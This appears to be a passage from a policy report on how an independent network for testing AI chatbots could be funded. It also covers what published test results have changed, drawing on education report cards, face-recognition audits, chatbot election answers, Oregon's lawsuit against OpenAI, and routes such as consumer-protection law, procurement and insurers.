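Foundations are the obvious source of money for a first round, but a foundation can have a conflict of interest even if no company funds it. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, is backed by the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. A network that took a grant from Coefficient Giving should disclose it wherever it publishes results about Anthropic or its competitors.

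Membership income could cover a modest programme. A thousand people paying $5 a month would provide $60,000 a year, enough for one round of testing if the testers were unpaid. The network would have to make clear that membership fees pay for testing whatever the result, because members who expected a bad result might leave the first time a product passed.

An industry levy could support much more testing. If each of the six companies in the Accord paid $50,000 a year, the $300,000 would cover four rounds with paid testers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund.

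A shared fund would be better than separate contracts because no single company could cut off an evaluator's funding. But the Forum is an industry body, and companies that disliked a group's results could still jointly refuse to fund it. A government could require companies by law to pay, and have an independent board distribute the money as fixed multi-year grants. Developers would then have no vote on which groups received money or which products those groups tested.

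The network should not depend on any one donor to survive. It could limit each donor to a quarter of its income and build a reserve of about $50,000, enough to run another round by hand with unpaid testers after a funder leaves. It could also sell sponsorship by the round, much as ASER Centre tells donors what it costs to survey a district, as long as sponsors couldn't choose which product or promise is tested.

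Free credits are the easiest offer from developers to refuse because they would save a network little money. In the example budget, AI use costs about $500 and subscriptions cost $1,600, together less than 4% of the total. A network that paid for both itself could use ordinary accounts that the developer had no reason to treat differently from other customers' accounts.

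## What changes after results are published

ASER helped make reading a national issue in India, but the share of rural fifth graders who could read a Grade 2 story was about 56% in 2008 and about 49% in 2024. Published results can change public debate without changing what governments or companies do, and new policies may not improve children's reading or a chatbot's behaviour. For both schools and AI, there is stronger evidence that publishing results affects debate than that it affects policy or outcomes.

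### ASER's influence in India and abroad

ASER Centre reports that India's eleventh and twelfth Five Year Plans cited its data, that the government's Economic Survey regularly cites it, and that 105 parliamentary questions have referred to it. These citations are good evidence that officials knew about ASER, but weak evidence that they changed policy because of it. The 105 questions probably include the one that Smriti Irani answered by dismissing ASER.

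Some evidence suggests that ASER has influenced policy. Development Asia's *How India's Citizen-Led Student Assessment Helps Improve Learning* says that several state governments use ASER's test and results to design teacher training. ACER's *Mapping progress* (2017) says that many state programmes now aim to improve learning in response to ASER. In 2022, the central government ran its own study of foundational skills, which until then only ASER had measured on a large scale. But ASER Centre's director wrote the Development Asia article, and neither source says how many programmes would have existed without the survey.

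ASER may also have influenced the United Nations. Its Millennium Development Goals of 2000 aimed to get every child into school, while the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 also cover what children learn. Ruth Levine, a former programme director at the Hewlett Foundation, is sure that ASER Centre's work led to the change. But Hewlett was ASER's main philanthropic funder, so she is not a neutral judge. A task force led by the Brookings Institution and UNESCO's statistics institute was also working on learning measures. Even under the new goal, too few countries reported results for reading and maths in Grades 2 and 3, so UN statisticians downgraded that indicator in 2023.

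The fall in fifth graders' reading doesn't prove that ASER failed. Schools closed for months during the pandemic, and we can't observe how reading would have changed without ASER. Results for Development's 2015 evaluation of citizen-led assessments found that they had helped put learning on national and international agendas, but found much less evidence that parents and communities had acted on the results.

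### Three studies of telling parents

Researchers have tested directly whether informing parents improves schools.

| | Uttar Pradesh, India | Kenya | Punjab, Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 280 villages | 550 households in 26 villages | 112 villages |
| What parents learned | How well the village's children could read | How their own child did on Uwezo's test | Scores for their own child and every school in the village |
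| Main result | No effect on schools | No detectable effect on parents' actions | Scores rose by 0.11 standard deviations |

*Pitfalls of Participatory Programs* (2010), by Abhijit Banerjee, Rukmini Banerji of Pratham and colleagues, randomly assigned Indian villages to four groups. In 65 villages, Pratham held meetings about schools and the committees through which parents could influence them. In another 65, it also taught residents to test children and draw up a village report card. In a third group of 65, it did all of this and trained volunteers to run reading camps after school. The other 85 villages received none of these programs.

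None of the three programmes increased parents' involvement in government schools, teachers' effort or pupils' learning in those schools. But children who went to the reading camps made large gains. Residents were willing to help children read once someone showed them how, but they didn't try to change the school. Education Next's *Should Your Next-Door Neighbor Assess Your Daughter’s Reading Skills?* notes that programmes to involve parents in running schools in Niger, Gambia, Mexico and Senegal also did worse where parents lacked the skills or authority to act.

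*Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?* (Evan Lieberman, Daniel Posner and Lily Tsai, 2014) compared matched villages in two Kenyan districts. Parents in some of the villages had received their children's Uwezo results and suggestions for helping them learn. These parents were no more likely than the others to help their children at home or press for better schools. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that information leads to action only if several conditions hold, including that people find it new, think the problem is theirs to solve, know what to do and expect it to work.

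The Kenyan study was small enough to miss a modest effect. With about 21 households per village and an intraclass correlation of only 0.05, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be around ±12 percentage points for an action that half of parents take. Matching the villages would narrow this somewhat. The Indian study was much larger, so its finding of no effect is more convincing.

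The Pakistani study, *Report Cards* (2017), by Tahir Andrabi, Jishnu Das and Asim Ijaz Khwaja, had a very different result. The researchers tested children in 112 villages that had both government and private schools, then gave report cards to parents and schools in a randomly chosen half. A year later, scores in those villages were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the others, enough to move an average pupil to about the 54th percentile. Private-school fees were 17% lower and primary enrolment was 4.5% higher. The researchers ran the tests themselves, so schools had little chance to inflate the gains.

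Competition is the most likely reason for the difference. Parents in Pakistan could compare named schools within walking distance, and each private school knew that its customers had seen its rivals' scores. Private schools that had scored badly improved most, while better ones mainly cut their fees. Few children changed schools, so the possibility of losing pupils seems to have been enough to prompt these changes. Parents in Uttar Pradesh learned that their village's children read badly, but had to work through a committee that many had never heard of. The studies also differ in country, period and content, so comparing them can't prove that competition was the reason.

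Chatbot users are closer to the Pakistani parents because they can switch products in minutes. But they need to know which product is better, and they can't learn that from a report on ChatGPT alone. A comparison also gives the developer a target. Common Sense Media found that some AI mental-health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. A parent who reads this knows that a faster alert is possible, although providing one is much easier for a specialised app than for a general chatbot with a billion users.

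### Face-recognition companies after an audit

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, is the best-known study of how AI companies respond to an audit. It followed *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test on the same three companies and two others. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

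| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. In the follow-up, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit didn't cover, had error rates similar to those of the named companies before their updates. This is good evidence that publicity helped, but not proof. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results for comparison, so they may have been improving too, and the named companies may have already planned their updates.

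The follow-up also used the same photographs, so it can't show how well the improvement carried over to other faces or tasks. Raji and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that a company could improve its system on the audited task and leave related tasks alone. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on a different task, matching two photographs of the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

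Some of the companies later withdrew products instead of improving them. In 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that identified a person's sex, even though its error rate in the follow-up had been very low. The audits, the protests and years of campaigning all contributed to the debate behind these decisions.

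### Copilot's election answers

In October 2023, the research groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch told Microsoft that Copilot was giving wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals in answers about Swiss and German elections. According to WIRED's *Microsoft’s AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies*, the researchers saw some improvement afterwards, but problems remained, and WIRED could reproduce many of the bad answers.

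Three years later, Copilot was wrong or out of date on about one in four questions about American voting. Bot Mutiny reports that a Microsoft spokesperson, Jessica Dash, responded that the company had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". In the quoted statement, she doesn't specify which answers improved, by how much, or whether the changes came before or after the October test. Someone could have found out by rerunning the questions before election day. Most of them can't be reused for this now because the deadlines have passed and the candidates will change, so a network would have to write new ones for the next election.

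A visible fix is much easier to verify. In 2024, five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in many American states, complained to X about its chatbot, Grok. Fortune (2024) reports that Grok then began directing people to Vote.gov before answering election questions. Anyone could check that the notice appeared, though it didn't make the answer below it correct.

Other companies did not necessarily follow. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy had improved, but the answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

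### Oregon's case against OpenAI

On 17 November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children, in breach of the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the state also wants civil penalties and a court order requiring parental controls and alerts to work as promised.

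According to Megaw, the complaint cites Common Sense Media's findings on age detection. Newsroom America reports that the campaign group behind *Safety Not Found* says its earlier research, *Fake Friend*, is helping Oregon's case. Neither OPB nor Megaw mentions *Fake Friend* in describing the complaint. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" of harmful replies, which could include *Fake Friend*. The group may also be helping in ways that don't appear in the complaint, but so far only its own statement supports the claim.

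Oregon had reasons to sue besides the tests. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that the suit arose from incidents across the country and from concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection. Oregon was also joining a campaign already under way. In June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint investigation, and the Florida Attorney General's Office filed a complaint under the state's deceptive practices law. Eight more states sued in October.

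Findings can lose important details when they are used in lawsuits. OPB says the complaint alleges that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Common Sense Media did get a few alerts on its long-running accounts. If Oregon ignores those alerts, OpenAI can easily respond by pointing to them.

A lawsuit can also settle questions that testers can't. Oregon can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over its records, which might show whether the system flagged the test conversations and why no alert went out. Oregon law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. Test results that a company received before publication could be evidence of what it knew. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and OpenAI says it will continue to consult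 experts and build safeguards.

It is harder to tell whether the tests have made ChatGPT safer. After *Fake Friend* came out in August 2025, OpenAI said it was still refining the chatbot's responses, according to PBS, and it introduced parental controls the next month. But in between, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, and the lawsuit may well have mattered more than the report.

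The influence on debate is easier to see. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the head of the campaign group presented its findings to New York City Council in October, alongside representatives of technology companies. Testers may also work with a developer on policy. In January 2026, Common Sense Media announced that it had partnered with OpenAI on a youth AI safety measure, months after rating ChatGPT a high risk.

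### Repairing only what was tested

Car manufacturers have responded to published crash results with repairs too narrow to protect everyone in the front seats equally. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and ratings improved. In 2016, the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger's side as well.

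An AI developer could fix its model's failures on only the scripts a network has published. To compare published and unpublished scripts more fairly, the network could write 120 scripts at once, split them at random into two halves and run each script five times in the same week. It would then publish one half and keep the other for the next round. Because the split is random, any difference in difficulty between the halves is due to chance, and the first runs give each half a starting score to compare later results against.

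Suppose both halves begin with a pass rate of 80%. Six months later, the product passes 96% of runs on the published scripts and 82% on the unpublished ones. Only about two points of the 16-point gain on the published scripts seem to reflect a general improvement. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on the 14-point difference between the two gains is between ±7 and ±12 points, depending on how much the scripts' relative difficulty stays the same, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If both halves had risen to 96%, the developer would have made the broad repair that parents need.

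The drawback of this method is that the network would have to withhold transcripts and account names for one round, because the developer could use either to recognise the unpublished scripts. The network's verdict on the promise should therefore use only the published half, which the developer can check.

### Fewer answers, narrower promises

A developer can also reduce errors by having its product answer fewer questions. Before the 2024 US election, The Decoder reported that Copilot and Gemini would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election. A refusal may be better than a wrong answer, but if a test counts only wrong answers, refusing will look like a complete fix.

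Suppose a chatbot gets 75 of 100 voting questions right and 25 wrong. After an update, it gets 60 right, gets 5 wrong and refuses 35. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 75% to 92%, but voters get 15 fewer correct answers. The network should publish all three counts and record whether each refusal directs the user to an official source.

The developer may instead change the promise. When OpenAI added the three-hour delay to its help pages, its description of the alerts became more accurate, but the alerts didn't arrive any sooner. A network should save a dated copy of every promise it tests and report whether the product or the wording changed. Otherwise, it could record a pass in the next round for a feature that hasn't changed.

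A good result can also mislead. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, later told potential customers that a panel using the ACLU's method had found Clearview's software 100% accurate. The ACLU rejected the comparison. Accuracy on clear official portraits of politicians is weak evidence of how well software identifies a suspect from a blurred security video.

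A network can't stop a company from citing a pass, but it can report the result in a way that is harder to exaggerate. "The alert arrived in all 40 tests of this version in March" is much harder to present as "independently proven safe" than a badge or a grade. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, forbids companies from using its ratings in advertising, and a network could adopt the same rule.

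### What could bind a developer

Reporting a problem only to the developer may achieve nothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes one such attempt. Publication adds pressure, but a developer can usually ignore that too unless someone with power over it acts.

| Route | What the finding would have to support | What the developer could face | Main weakness |
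|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | A claim was false or misleading | Court orders, refunds and penalties | Slow, and companies can avoid specific claims |
| Procurement | The product doesn't meet the buyer's needs | Lost or stricter contracts | Affects only organisations that buy the product |
| Regulators | The product breaks a rule | Bans, fines and required changes | Depends on the regulator's powers and priorities |
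| Insurers | The product is likely to cause costly losses | Higher premiums or refusal of cover | Insurers need data on losses as well as failures |

Consumer-protection law fits a testing network best because it also starts with a company's public claim. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text and that Workado had developed the software mainly for academic writing. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without good evidence and to notify its customers. Independent testing helped produce this binding order, although Workado is a far smaller company than OpenAI.

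Schools and public agencies could act faster by writing a test into their contracts. A 2024 FTC case shows why they should do so before signing. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what its AI weapons scanners could detect, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at school. The settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their multi-year contracts. A school buying a chatbot could instead sign a contract that lets it cancel if the product fails an agreed test twice.

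Regulators can repeat a volunteer's test instead of relying on the volunteer's word. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited media reports and tests in which the chatbot gave children unsuitable replies. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million for breaching data-protection law. A network that published its scripts would make such checks easier for regulators, provided the failure broke a rule they could enforce.

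There is no clear public case of an insurer changing a chatbot developer's terms because of an outside test, and the market is still new. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Other insurers have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An insurer would benefit from a network's pass rates only if it could also estimate how often a failure leads to a claim and how much the claim costs. Those estimates may come sooner for a chatbot's mistakes in handling refunds than for a missed alert about a teenager.
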